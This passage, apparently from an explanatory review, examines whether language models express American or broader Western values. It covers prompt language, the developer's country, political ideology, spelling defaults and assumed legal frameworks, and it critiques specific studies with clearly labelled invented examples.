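The researchers changed how they scored the answers between the two versions. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to sort the interviews in the first version and the newer GPT-4.1 mini in the published one. The published paper also describes custom coding for survey questions with reversed scales. Mistakes in either step could reorder the topics and change which country a model seems to match. The highest agreement scores rose from about 0.4 to about 0.7, which would make sense if the first version contained many such mistakes.

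The published counts deserve more trust because the new sorting matched the researchers' hand labels on 91% of 200 statements. Anyone who cites this study for an American skew in Dutch is citing a result that the researchers have since replaced.

### Could a model that ignores language produce the same pattern?

Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on how many countries share a language. Danish and Dutch text comes mostly from one country each, so it may reflect a fairly uniform set of values, whereas English and Portuguese text comes from several countries.

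There is a simpler possibility. Suppose a model gives exactly the same answers in all four languages, and that its fixed values are close to those of northern Europeans and Americans. With invented agreement scores, the test would come out like this:

| Prompt language | Agreement with Americans | Agreement with local people | US bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | 0.60 | 0.62 | −0.02 |
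| Danish | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Portuguese | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

This reproduces the published pattern almost exactly, even though the language of the prompt has no effect. The assumed values are realistic, since the models in *LLMs and Cultural Values* matched Dutch people about as closely as they matched Americans, and matched Brazilians much less closely.

Real models don't ignore language completely. Rystrøm and colleagues found that answers were less consistent between languages than within one. To find out whether Dutch prompts bring out Dutch values, though, one would have to compare the same model's answers in two languages:

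effect of Dutch = (Dutch agreement − US agreement, with Dutch prompts) − (Dutch agreement − US agreement, with English prompts)

In the invented example, this is 0.02 − 0.02, or zero.

Japanese would be a good test of the two explanations. Almost all Japanese text comes from one country, so Rystrøm and colleagues' explanation predicts little or no US bias. But models prompted in English match Americans better than they match Japanese people, so if language has little effect, a US bias should appear in Japanese too. The researchers propose Japanese for future work, along with Spanish and Swahili.

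The Dutch and Danish results count against a purely American skew. When the prompt was in Dutch, none of the nine models agreed more with Americans than with the Dutch.

### Which English-speaking countries?

The English results are one of the few direct comparisons between American values and those of other English-speaking countries. All nine models agreed more with Americans, which seems to be good evidence that the skew is specifically American.

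However, the comparison group is much broader than the usual list of English-speaking countries. In the first version, Rystrøm and colleagues compared the United States with Canada, Britain, Northern Ireland, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore, Kenya and Nigeria. The published version also includes Kenya in the group. Kenyans and Nigerians are far more religious than Britons or Australians and have very different views on sexual morality, so including them probably lowers the group's average.

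Suppose a model's agreement is 0.40 with Americans and with each of the populations of Canada, Britain, Northern Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, 0.30 with Singaporeans, and 0.20 with both Kenyans and Nigerians. Its average agreement with the eight populations other than Americans is about 0.34, so it would have a US bias of 0.06, even though it agrees with Britons and Canadians as much as with Americans.

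The first version also compared the countries one by one. The OpenAI models were closest to the United States, while the Gemma models were closest to Canada. Both model families come from American companies, so this split doesn't fit well with the idea that American development always produces American values. But the first version used the older sorting method, and its scores don't correct for differences in how consistent the models were.

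### What inconsistent answers do to the comparison

Rystrøm and colleagues measured consistency as the correlation between repeated answers on the same topics. Resampled human answers scored between 0.66 and 0.84. The models scored lower, especially in languages other than English.

Random variation weakens correlations. If the survey averages are reliable and only the model's answers are noisy, a standard approximation is:

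measured agreement = true agreement × √consistency

If a model's true agreement is 0.80 with Americans and 0.70 with Danes, a consistency of 0.49 gives measured scores of 0.56 and 0.49, a gap of 0.07. A consistency of 0.25 gives scores of 0.40 and 0.35, a gap of 0.05. A real US bias is therefore harder to detect in a language in which the model answers less consistently, which could explain some of the missing bias in Danish. The same noise would also hide a lead for Denmark.

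The researchers ran a separate regression to test whether models with better language skills match local values better. They controlled for consistency in this regression, but not in the one for US bias. Consistency strongly predicted agreement with local values, but models that were better at a language did not reliably agree more with the people who speak it. Agreement rose with language skill for Gemma in all four languages, while for the OpenAI models it fell in English and Portuguese and didn't clearly change in Danish or Dutch. In the paper's first version, the OpenAI result for English had been positive.

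### Changing the language or naming the country

Two larger studies compared the effect of translating the prompt with that of naming a country in it, and they seem to disagree.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that the language of the prompt had less effect than naming the country. When the prompt was in a country's language but didn't name the country, the average correlation with its people's values was 0.47. When the prompt named the country, the average was 0.55 to 0.57, and it made little difference whether the prompt was also in the country's language. For the nine countries tabulated earlier, English prompts that named no country already averaged 0.45, so translation alone seems to have added very little.

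Prompting in other languages weakened the match with Americans, but it also weakened the match with Germans and the Dutch, as the earlier table showed. English prompts therefore raised agreement with several rich countries, not just the United States.

Liu and colleagues were more positive about prompting in the local language. They tested ten countries in eight languages and found that this was effective in over 82% of 240 cases. The table gives their agreement scores for Germany and China, as an average over the eight models and for GPT-5 alone.

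| | English, no country named | Local language, no country named | English, country named | Local language, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, eight models | 0.841 | 0.861 | 0.861 | 0.877 |
| Germany, GPT-5 | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.913 | 0.913 |
| China, eight models | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.836 | 0.859 |
| China, GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.898 |

On average, asking in German improved agreement with Germans as much as naming Germany did, and doing both improved it more. GPT-5, the newest model in the study, behaved more like the models in *LLMs and Cultural Values*. Naming the country helped it much more than switching language did, and switching language added almost nothing once the prompt named the country. Naming the country also helped DeepSeek-R1 more than switching language did, for both Germany and China.

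The 82% figure is based on 240 cases, which combine eight models, ten countries and three starting prompts: a plain prompt, one that names the country, and one that names the country and gives examples of its people's real answers. Only 80 of the cases test language by itself. The improvements could also be tiny. For Germany and China, the score rose in 45 of the 48 comparisons, but in one of them it rose only from 0.9129 to 0.9130.

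The average gain of 0.020 for Germany is also modest. On a four-option question, it is like six respondents in a hundred moving to an adjacent option.

### How both results can be right

The age of the models doesn't explain the disagreement, because both studies included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The two agreement scores measure different things, however. Here are invented average answers to three questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

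| Question | German people | Model, English prompt | Model, German prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The German prompt halves the model's distance from the Germans, so a score based on distance, like the one Liu and colleagues used, goes up. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's score, which is based on correlation, would stay the same because the correlation is already perfect with the English prompt.

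Liu and colleagues also compared the full spread of answers. If half of Germans call something very important and the other half call it not at all important, a model that gives only middling answers has the right average but the wrong spread. If a German prompt made the model's answers more divided, the distance-based score would rise, but the average, and so the correlation, would not change.

The studies also set different tasks. Liu and colleagues asked models to estimate public opinion. A question in German is a good clue about which public to describe, so a model could use the language much as it would use the country's name. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked models to choose a single answer. Their 23 questions also divide countries sharply, while countries may disagree less on many of Liu and colleagues' 144.

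So prompts in the local language probably make models' estimates of public opinion somewhat more accurate, without much changing which issues the models favour or oppose. The second finding matters more for the Western skew. Liu and colleagues' results can't show whether German prompts make the answers less American, because none of the ten countries was English-speaking. For DeepSeek-R1, a German prompt raised the score for Germany from 0.854 to 0.872, still below the 0.897 for the United States with English prompts. There is no score for agreement with Americans when the prompt is in German, which would settle the question.

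### Atari's test in Spanish

In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT the WVS questions in English and collected 1,000 answers to each. They measured each country's distance from the United States and also ran a cluster analysis to find the countries whose answers were most similar to GPT's. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands.

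Atari later told a journalist that the team had repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions translated into Spanish. The results were "largely unchanged", according to *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026). Atari took this to mean that the cause lies in the training data and the human feedback used in post-training.

The interview gives no scores and doesn't name the newer models, so this is weak evidence. It is also unclear what stayed the same. With English prompts, Uruguay was already one of GPT's two nearest neighbours, so an unchanged ranking with Spanish prompts would still put a Spanish-speaking country near the top. To tell an American skew from a wider one, we would need to know whether Spanish prompts moved the models away from the United States and towards Spain, Uruguay or Mexico.

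Atari and three co-authors have published a related experiment in more detail, but it tested a different ability. They asked models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about morality (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

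To test whether English prompts were the cause, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the local languages, including Spanish, Arabic and Urdu. The models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. This shows that translating the prompt doesn't remove a model's errors about a population. It doesn't show the models' default answers, because the models were estimating other people's values.

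### Moral judgments in each country's own language

Vicario and colleagues covered far more countries but tested only one model, GPT-4o mini, from 2024. They gave it 13 questions from the WVS and the European Values Study about whether things such as divorce, tax cheating or the death penalty are justifiable. They used the surveys' own wording in every language in which people had taken them, and asked each question ten times.

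For countries with several languages, the score is an average of the model's answers in each language, weighted by that language's share of the interviews. Canada's score, for example, is about 77% English and 23% French.

The answers differed considerably between languages, but the differences didn't follow language families. Agreement was highest for English-speaking and western European countries, even though the model answered in German for Germany and in Dutch for the Netherlands. A close match with western Europe therefore doesn't require English prompts. As in the study by Rystrøm and colleagues, a model whose values barely depended on language could produce the same result.

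The design also separates the effect of English from the values of particular English-speaking countries. All the interviews in Britain, Australia and New Zealand were in English, and so were 86% of those in Kenya. The model's answers for Kenya were therefore mostly the same as its answers for Britain, so any large difference in how well they match the two populations must come mainly from differences between the respondents.

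The Western pattern was strongest on personal morality, and other subjects looked quite different:

| Subjects | The model's answers |
|---|---|
| Benefit fraud, fare dodging, tax cheating, bribery | Almost never justifiable in any language, and stricter than people in most countries |
| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Close to the range of WEIRD countries in every language |
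| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More permissive than people outside WEIRD countries, with mixed differences inside them |
| Political violence | Usually more permissive than people, and very different between languages |

On homosexuality and abortion, the model's answers stayed close to the values of WEIRD countries when the prompts were in other languages. One passage in the paper calls these answers more restrictive than local opinion outside those countries. This seems to be a slip, since the paper also reports that people in WEIRD countries are more accepting and that the model's answers cluster near theirs.

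The model's strictness about tax cheating and bribery isn't especially Western, because it was stricter than people almost everywhere. A developer's efforts to stop a model from endorsing illegal behaviour could produce this strictness in any language. Including such questions in an agreement score may make a model appear closer to countries whose people also condemn these acts strongly, whatever they think about religion or sex.

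Vicario and colleagues' results by subject combine the death penalty with suicide and prostitution, so they don't show the answers on the death penalty alone. The death penalty may be the best question for separating English-speaking countries from other Western ones, and the same countries may divide differently on the other two subjects.

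## Models built outside the United States

GPT-4o mini and most of the other models in the language experiments came from American companies. If American developers give their models American values, models from China, France or India should answer value surveys differently. So far the differences have been small. The developer's country seems to matter more for how models describe politicians and international disputes.

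### Ten Chinese and ten American models

The largest direct comparison comes from Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*. They tested 20 models, released between 2023 and mid-2025:

| American | Chinese |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4 | Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash | Kimi 1.5, Kimi K2 |
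| Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick | ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4-Plus, Yi-34B, Baichuan2 |

The models answered two questionnaires. The first was a set of 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are justifiable, and 2,808 Chinese people and 2,357 Americans had also answered it. The second was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, which 517 Chinese people and 515 Americans had also answered. Its 36 statements cover care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they have earned), loyalty, authority and purity.

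Each model answered each questionnaire 20 times per condition. The researchers averaged those answers and used cosine similarity to compare the average with each respondent's answers. They first adjusted each set of answers to have a mean of zero, which makes cosine similarity the same as an ordinary correlation. As in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, a model can therefore have a high similarity to a population while giving more permissive answers on every question.

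For the main test, they compared Chinese respondents with the answers to Chinese prompts and American respondents with the answers to English prompts. The prompts gave the model no nationality. They then fitted this regression:

similarity = a + b₁ × nationality + b₂ × origin + b₃ × nationality × origin

The respondent's nationality and the model's origin are each coded as 0.5 for China and −0.5 for the United States. On the WVS questions, b₁ was −0.30, so the models' answers correlated much better with Americans' answers than with Chinese people's. The effect of the model's origin on this gap, b₃, was only 0.03. The gap in favor of Americans was therefore about 0.285 for the Chinese models and 0.315 for the American ones.

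These figures cover 15 models and exclude Claude Opus 4, GPT-4, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and ERNIE 4.5, which each refused at least one question on all 20 attempts. On the moral questionnaire, all the models were again closer to Americans, and a model's origin made no detectable difference to the gap.

Correlations with individuals also depend on how much the members of a population agree with one another. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese answers correlated slightly better with individual Americans than with individual Chinese people. Some of the American lead could therefore come from greater disagreement among the Chinese respondents. But the lead was substantially larger for all 20 models than for the average Chinese answers, so this can't explain all of it.

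### Which questions produce the American lead

Haslett and colleagues recalculated the correlations after removing one WVS question at a time. With every question included, the American lead in this regression was 0.278. The table lists the questions whose removal reduced it most.

| Question removed | Reduction in the American lead | Chinese respondents, compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality | 0.028 | Less accepting |
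| Corporal punishment | 0.025 | More accepting |
| Casual sex | 0.019 | Less accepting |
| Taking government benefits illicitly | 0.018 | More accepting |
| Abortion | 0.008 | Less accepting |
| Divorce | 0.007 | Less accepting |

No single question accounts for more than about a tenth of the lead. On average, the Chinese models were slightly more accepting of homosexuality than the American ones, the opposite of what one would expect if they had absorbed Chinese public opinion.

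On the moral questionnaire, the lead was 0.175, and removing the statements about care reduced it by 0.056, or about a third. Americans and the models both rated these statements higher than any others, while Chinese respondents gave them only average ratings. Removing the statements about authority or loyalty made the lead slightly larger.

The study's main limit is that its only Western respondents were American. In the Pew figures, Germans and Swedes are even more accepting of homosexuality, abortion and divorce than Americans are. They would probably also have matched the models better than Chinese respondents did, and perhaps better than Americans did, if the study had included them. None of the six questions is about the death penalty, on which Americans tend to differ from Germans and Swedes. The values the researchers call American could equally be Western, or those of secular, socially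 liberal people in many countries.

### Chinese prompts and Chinese identities

The researchers also varied the language of the prompt and told some models that they were Chinese or American. The table shows how much the correlation rose when each factor matched the respondent's nationality.

| Matching factor | WVS questions | Moral questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | 0.042 | 0.017 |
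| Identity given to the model | 0.038 | 0.014 |
| Country of the developer | 0.008 | 0.004 |

If the effects of using a Chinese model, a Chinese prompt and a Chinese identity simply add up, they would together reduce the American lead on the WVS questions by 0.088, from 0.30 to about 0.21. The model would still be much closer to Americans. On these questions, a Chinese identity even moved the American models slightly further towards Chinese respondents than it moved the Chinese models.

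In Sukiennik and colleagues' role-playing experiment with models from 2024 or earlier, the five Chinese models imitated Americans better than the five American models did, with both English and Chinese prompts. The deviation ratio's tendency to favour unusual countries can't explain this result. Both groups of models imitated the same Americans, so only the size of their errors could make their ratios differ.

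The sample was small, though. Three of the five Chinese models were different sizes of Qwen 2.5, and the American group included the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GLM-4, a small Chinese model, had the best average ratio of all ten models. The Chinese group's lead may therefore reflect a few models that were good at role-play. Still, models from Chinese developers can evidently learn how Americans answer surveys.

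### How models describe political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, found much clearer differences by region. They asked 19 models from 2024 or earlier to describe 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. The first prompt simply asked the model to tell the user about the person. In a new conversation, the same model read the description and rated, on a five-point scale, how positively its writer seemed to view the person.

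The researchers labelled each figure with political positions, such as support for minority groups or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each label. Western models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism. Models from Arab countries were relatively negative about many of the same figures, and Chinese models were especially negative about critics of China.

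Ratings differed most between American models prompted in English and Chinese models prompted in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much higher than the Chinese models did. The figures the Chinese models rated higher were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison combines the effects of prompt language and the models' country of origin.

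Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures than xAI's Grok, and Alibaba's Qwen was friendlier to the United States and Europe than Baidu's model was. The study, published in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026, treated Western countries as a single group, so its regional results can't show whether American models differ from European ones. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects may be fairly small in isolation (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

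*Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) classified American, European, Chinese and Middle Eastern models by political orientation and found no statistically significant association with region. The American models were more often centre-right, while the Chinese and Middle Eastern ones leaned slightly centre-left. A left-right scale may miss the differences that Buyl and colleagues found, since a model whose answers favour redistribution can still give hostile descriptions of Chinese dissidents.

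### Why survey values and political judgments can differ

Buyl and colleagues compared the models with one another, while Haslett and colleagues compared them with people. Suppose that 60% of Americans and 30% of Chinese people support some liberal value, and that American models express it 70% of the time and Chinese models 60%. The Chinese models would be less liberal than the American ones, as their origin would suggest, but they would match the American public and be 30 points from the Chinese public.

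A developer in China has strong political reasons to control what a model says about Hong Kong or the Communist Party, and fewer reasons to control what it says about divorce. Post-training can change the model's answers on these political subjects without changing its answers on divorce.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, give evidence that this can happen. They tested seven small models, each in a version with only pretraining and a version with post-training. The models read about invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles to separate a preference for a country from a preference for attackers or defenders.

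One study measured preferences in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B was close to neutral on China before post-training, at −0.15, and at 2.91 afterwards, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Nguyen and Ahmad placed the same model at 3.38 on the self-expression axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, close to GPT-4o at 3.66. A model can therefore take China's side in a dispute and still give typically Western answers to a values survey.

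In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the model in the direction one would expect from its developer's country. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. But Qwen was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China.

People's survey answers are also an imperfect guide to how they judge particular cases. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, studied more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants' answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they would put first in specific situations, and their priorities could reverse from one topic to another. Models are unlikely to be more consistent.

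### Mistral beside American and Chinese models

The French company Mistral is the European developer that appears most often in these studies. Averaging the positions that Nguyen and Ahmad published gives a rough comparison of models by country of origin. Most of these models are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Higher scores mean more emphasis on self-expression and more secular values.

| Origin | Models | Self-expression | Secular values |
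|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 2, Phi-3 Mini | 2.97 | −0.04 |
| China | Three sizes of Qwen 2.5, Yi-6B | 2.80 | 1.92 |
| France | Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 |

The American and Chinese averages for self-expression are nearly equal, although individual American models range from 0.88 to 6.05. The Chinese models look more secular only because of the two smallest Qwen models. Mistral-7B is the most traditional of the three groups, which would be surprising if it reflected French values. However, its position changed more with the tone of the prompt than any other model's, so its score deserves little weight.

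Wightman and colleagues included newer Mistral models in their European Social Survey comparison. Mistral Medium 3.5 averaged an agreement score of 0.581 or 0.584 with European respondents, depending on its reasoning effort. This was level with GPT-5.5 (0.581) and below DeepSeek V4 (0.608) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745). Mistral Large scored 0.708, partly because it often chose the middle of the scale. The two Mistral models differ from each other far more than Mistral Medium differs from GPT-5.5. But broadly the same groups of Europeans agreed most with the models, whichever company had built them.

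In the experiment by Bladon and Bent, a post-trained Mistral 7B favoured France only when the prompt was in French. Its score rose from −1.46 in English to 0.45 in French. In English, however, the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers, so the size of the change is uncertain.

### Publicly funded European models

Several European projects have built models partly to reduce dependence on American companies. These models include Apertus from Switzerland, EuroLLM, and Teuken from the German project OpenGPT-X. No published test appears to compare any of the three with national populations on the WVS or a similar survey.

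*Apertus* (2025) includes a Swiss AI Charter, a set of written principles based on Switzerland's constitutional values and democratic traditions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes training the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model to follow this charter, and reports scores for how well each released model follows it. A high score would show that a model follows the charter's principles, but not that it answers questions about religion or abortion as Swiss people do.

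Buyl and colleagues tested Teuken, whose developers, they note, wanted it to reflect European values better than English-centred models do. When prompted in French and Spanish, it was an outlier at the progressive end of the range. This suggests that its training made some difference, but the study didn't compare its ratings with the views of Germans or other Europeans.

Knowledge tests are more common. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models from 2024 or earlier on questions from citizenship tests and school exams, among other sources. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o on Chinese questions (85% to 82%), but GPT-4o beat Mistral's 123-billion-parameter model on French questions (98% to 95%) and Naver's HyperClovaX on Korean ones (88% to 72%). These scores can't replace a values survey, because a model could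 know a country's history and still not share its people's values.

### Arabic and Indian models

AceGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model that Saudi and Chinese institutions developed for Arabic speakers, could have been a good test of regional training, but Nguyen and Ahmad couldn't place it on the map because it refused to answer the question about national pride. As an illustration, they used the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, which put AceGPT near countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Middle Eastern or North African country nearby. They don't treat this position as reliable. They also asked all their questions in English, which may not suit an Arabic model.

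Better evidence comes from India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six Indian models with six global ones, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 3.1. When prompted in English with no country named, every Indian model was farther from India on the Inglehart-Welzel map than the United States was.

They also used 94 questions from Pew's international surveys on which Indians and Americans disagree, and calculated:

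lean = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) ÷ (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

The score runs from −1 for a fully American model to 1 for a fully Indian one. None of the Indian models leaned significantly towards India. Sarvam-M, the Indian model that came closest to India on the map, scored −0.22. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, it put 98% of its probability on "very bad", the answer that 63% of Americans and 17% of Indians gave.

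As in the study by Haslett and colleagues, the United States was the only Western country in the comparison, so the lean could be towards Western opinion in general.

### Why developers elsewhere may produce similar models

One possible reason is that developers in different countries train on much of the same web text, about half of which is in English. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these comparisons varied the training text alone. Training on text in the local language may not remove the skew, either. Chae and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Naous and colleagues, which found Western biases even in models trained only on Arabic text.

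Some regional models are also built on foreign ones. Sarvam-M is a further-trained version of a Mistral model, and Thai and Nordic models in the study by Chae and colleagues began as Meta's Llama 3. The inheritance is well documented in these cases, and additional training doesn't reliably remove the skew. Sarvam-M leaned further towards American opinion than the Mistral model it came from.

Developers may also train on the outputs of American models, which is called distillation. Haslett and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for the values of Chinese models. They cite OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek trained on data from GPT models, and anecdotes of DeepSeek's model identifying itself as GPT-4. This is some evidence that DeepSeek trained on GPT outputs, but not that doing so passed on answers about divorce or homosexuality. It also concerns only one of the Chinese companies in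 the study. To test the idea, researchers could take two copies of the same model, train each on the outputs of a model with different values, and then give both copies the same survey.

Competition on shared benchmarks is the most speculative explanation. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Alibaba may have made Qwen more international in outlook to outperform Western models on global leaderboards, whereas Baidu was aiming at the Chinese market. They didn't test this, and a wish to attract foreign customers could have had the same effect.

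Shared post-training methods are a somewhat better supported explanation. According to *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, post-training narrows the range of values that models express and tends to raise their scores on socially desirable traits. This could make models from different countries more alike, but it doesn't explain why they end up closer to Western publics. Haslett and colleagues point out that developers commonly train models to be harmless, and that avoiding harm is central to the care statements that Americans rated highly. Harmlessness training less obviously explains why a model would approve of casual sex.

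## American defaults in open-ended writing

Models from American, Chinese and French companies answer value surveys in similar ways, and the surveys can barely separate American values from British or German ones. Ordinary writing shows nationality more clearly, for example in whether it uses "color" or "colour" and mentions the IRS or HMRC. When a prompt in English names no country, models mostly use American wording, and if they settle on one country's rules, those are usually American too. But a model could default to American spelling and tax rules without having American moral values, or the reverse.

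### GPT-3 and the Australian gun law

Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, looked for American values in summaries. They gave GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, texts with a clear moral or political message and asked it to summarize them, sometimes for a seven-year-old. They ran each test three to five times, and in almost every set at least one summary changed the message. These are some of the 12 texts they list:

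| Text | Original message | What GPT-3 produced |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law | Public safety requires strict gun control | A warning that the government would confiscate all guns |
| Angela Merkel on refugees, 2015 | Germany has a duty to help refugees | Support for limiting immigration |
| French report on secularism, 2003 | Secularism is a value worth defending | A claim that France is not a democracy |
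| UN convention on women's rights | Women should make their own reproductive choices | Views leaning against abortion |
| Malcolm X, "The Ballot or the Bullet" | Black Americans denied the vote should rise up | A claim that the Democrats are the party of the Ku Klux Klan |
| Tarana Burke, founder of #MeToo | Women have a right to be free from sexual violence | The same message |

The Australian firearms law was the only text from a mainly English-speaking country other than the United States. It calls gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety. GPT-3 generated text describing the law as a step towards "the confiscation of all firearms, and the end of the right to self-defense", and urging Australians to oppose it. That sounds much more like American gun politics than Australian. In WVS figures the researchers cite, 28% of Americans and 5% of Australians had carried a weapon for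 security.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 often moved texts towards the dominant values of the United States. Their own figures only partly support this. GPT-3's summaries on guns and immigration resembled one side of American politics more than majority opinion. In a 2019 poll, 47% of Americans put gun rights ahead of gun control, and in the WVS 32% thought that immigration increases unemployment. GPT-3 also distorted Malcolm X, who was American, so some of the changes may simply be a weak model's errors.

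The researchers chose the texts and judged the changes themselves, and a few summaries of one Australian law can't show how GPT-3 treated Australian or British values in general. Gun control is still a good topic for testing current models, because Americans and Australians disagree about it so much.

### Spelling and vocabulary

Much larger samples exist for spelling and vocabulary. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and counted how often each form appeared in public training data. In six pretraining collections, the American share ranged from 73% (Wikipedia) to 87% (a collection of books) for spelling, and from 61% to 75% for vocabulary. In 21 public post-training datasets, 76% of nearly 29 million matches were American. Companies don't publish most of their training data, so the proportions there may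 differ.

The researchers then tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, on general questions that contained none of the listed words. They asked for answers of about 50 words, either in "English" or in "British English". Their program breaks each answer into overlapping phrases of two to five words and looks up how common each phrase is in American and British books:

score = log₂(frequency in American books ÷ frequency in British books)

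A phrase scores 1 if it is twice as common in American books as in British ones, and −1 if the reverse is true. The program adds up the evidence for each side, giving more weight to phrases that clearly differ in frequency or contain a listed word, and labels the answer according to the larger total. It correctly labelled 93% of 1,500 passages from HuffPost and the BBC.

The table shows the percentage of answers labelled American for seven of the models, on the more formal of two sets of questions.

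| Model | Developer's country | Asked for English | Asked for British English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 79 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 76 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | United States | 76 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 75 | 42 |
| Mistral Small | France | 74 | 48 |
| StableLM 2 | Britain | 74 | 70 |
| Falcon3 | United Arab Emirates | 74 | 66 |

The developer's country made almost no difference to the default, and even StableLM 2, a British model, wrote mostly American English. StableLM 2 also inherited part of its design. Its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces, divides every listed word exactly as GPT-4's does.

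By the same method, 72% to 80% of the text in the pretraining collections was American. American English was therefore about as common in the models' answers as in the kind of text they learn from. The figures for British English are less certain because the program must label every answer, even those with hardly any distinctive wording, and because the researchers checked it on news passages, not on short chatbot answers.

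British spelling is also standard in Australia and New Zealand, so this test can distinguish American English from British and Australian English, but not British from Australian.

Models can prefer American wording without giving worse answers to people who write differently. Nayeem and Rafiei measured what models write, but didn't compare the quality of answers to American, British and Australian users. They cite earlier research that found systematic disparities in how language software handles South Asian Englishes and African American English. African American English is itself American, so a preference for one nation's English can't fully explain these disparities.

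### Whose law applies

A model's assumptions about laws and institutions matter more than its spelling, because a British worker who gets American advice about redundancy may miss a deadline. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They gave the prompts in English and Chinese to seven models: GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Chat and two small Qwen models. A bilingual annotator recorded whose rules each answer used.

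The table combines all seven models' answers to the English prompts, 420 in each column.

| Rules used in the answer | No extra instruction | Told to give only one answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24% | 75% |
| China | 4% | 1% |
| Any other single country or region | 1% | 16% |
| Several countries | 46% | Under 1% |
| No particular country | 25% | 8% |

Without extra instructions, the models usually compared countries or stayed general, which is sensible when the user hasn't named a country. When they did settle on one, it was usually the United States. By these percentages, 99 answers used American rules, 15 used Chinese rules (14 of them from the Chinese models), and only five used those of any other country or region. A default to the English-speaking countries in general should have produced more British, Canadian and Australian answers.

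When the models had to give one answer, the share for other countries and regions rose to 16%. Wang and Suresh don't say which these were, though the category includes Britain, India and the European Union. A few of the prompts, such as those on value-added tax and personal data, suit Europe better than the United States.

The wording of some prompts may have encouraged American answers. Those prompts include "labor unions" and "criminal defense", where a British writer would put "trade unions" and "defence". Wang and Suresh didn't vary the spelling. Repeating the test with British spelling would show whether spelling affects the answers, and whether users who write in British English still get American law.

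Real questions produce much lower figures. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected English questions that people had asked chatbots and gave them to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Another model checked whether each answer used American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question pointed to a country. About 9% of the answers did, and about 13% did when the models could search the web.

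These figures aren't comparable with the 75% above. Many real questions, such as which foods are high in protein, have the same answer everywhere, so a country was rarely relevant to the answer. The checking model also missed about a quarter of the failures that human annotators found in a sample covering several kinds of failure. Because Ceron and colleagues looked only for American framing, their results don't show how often answers were framed around Britain or Germany.

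### Emergency numbers and drinking ages

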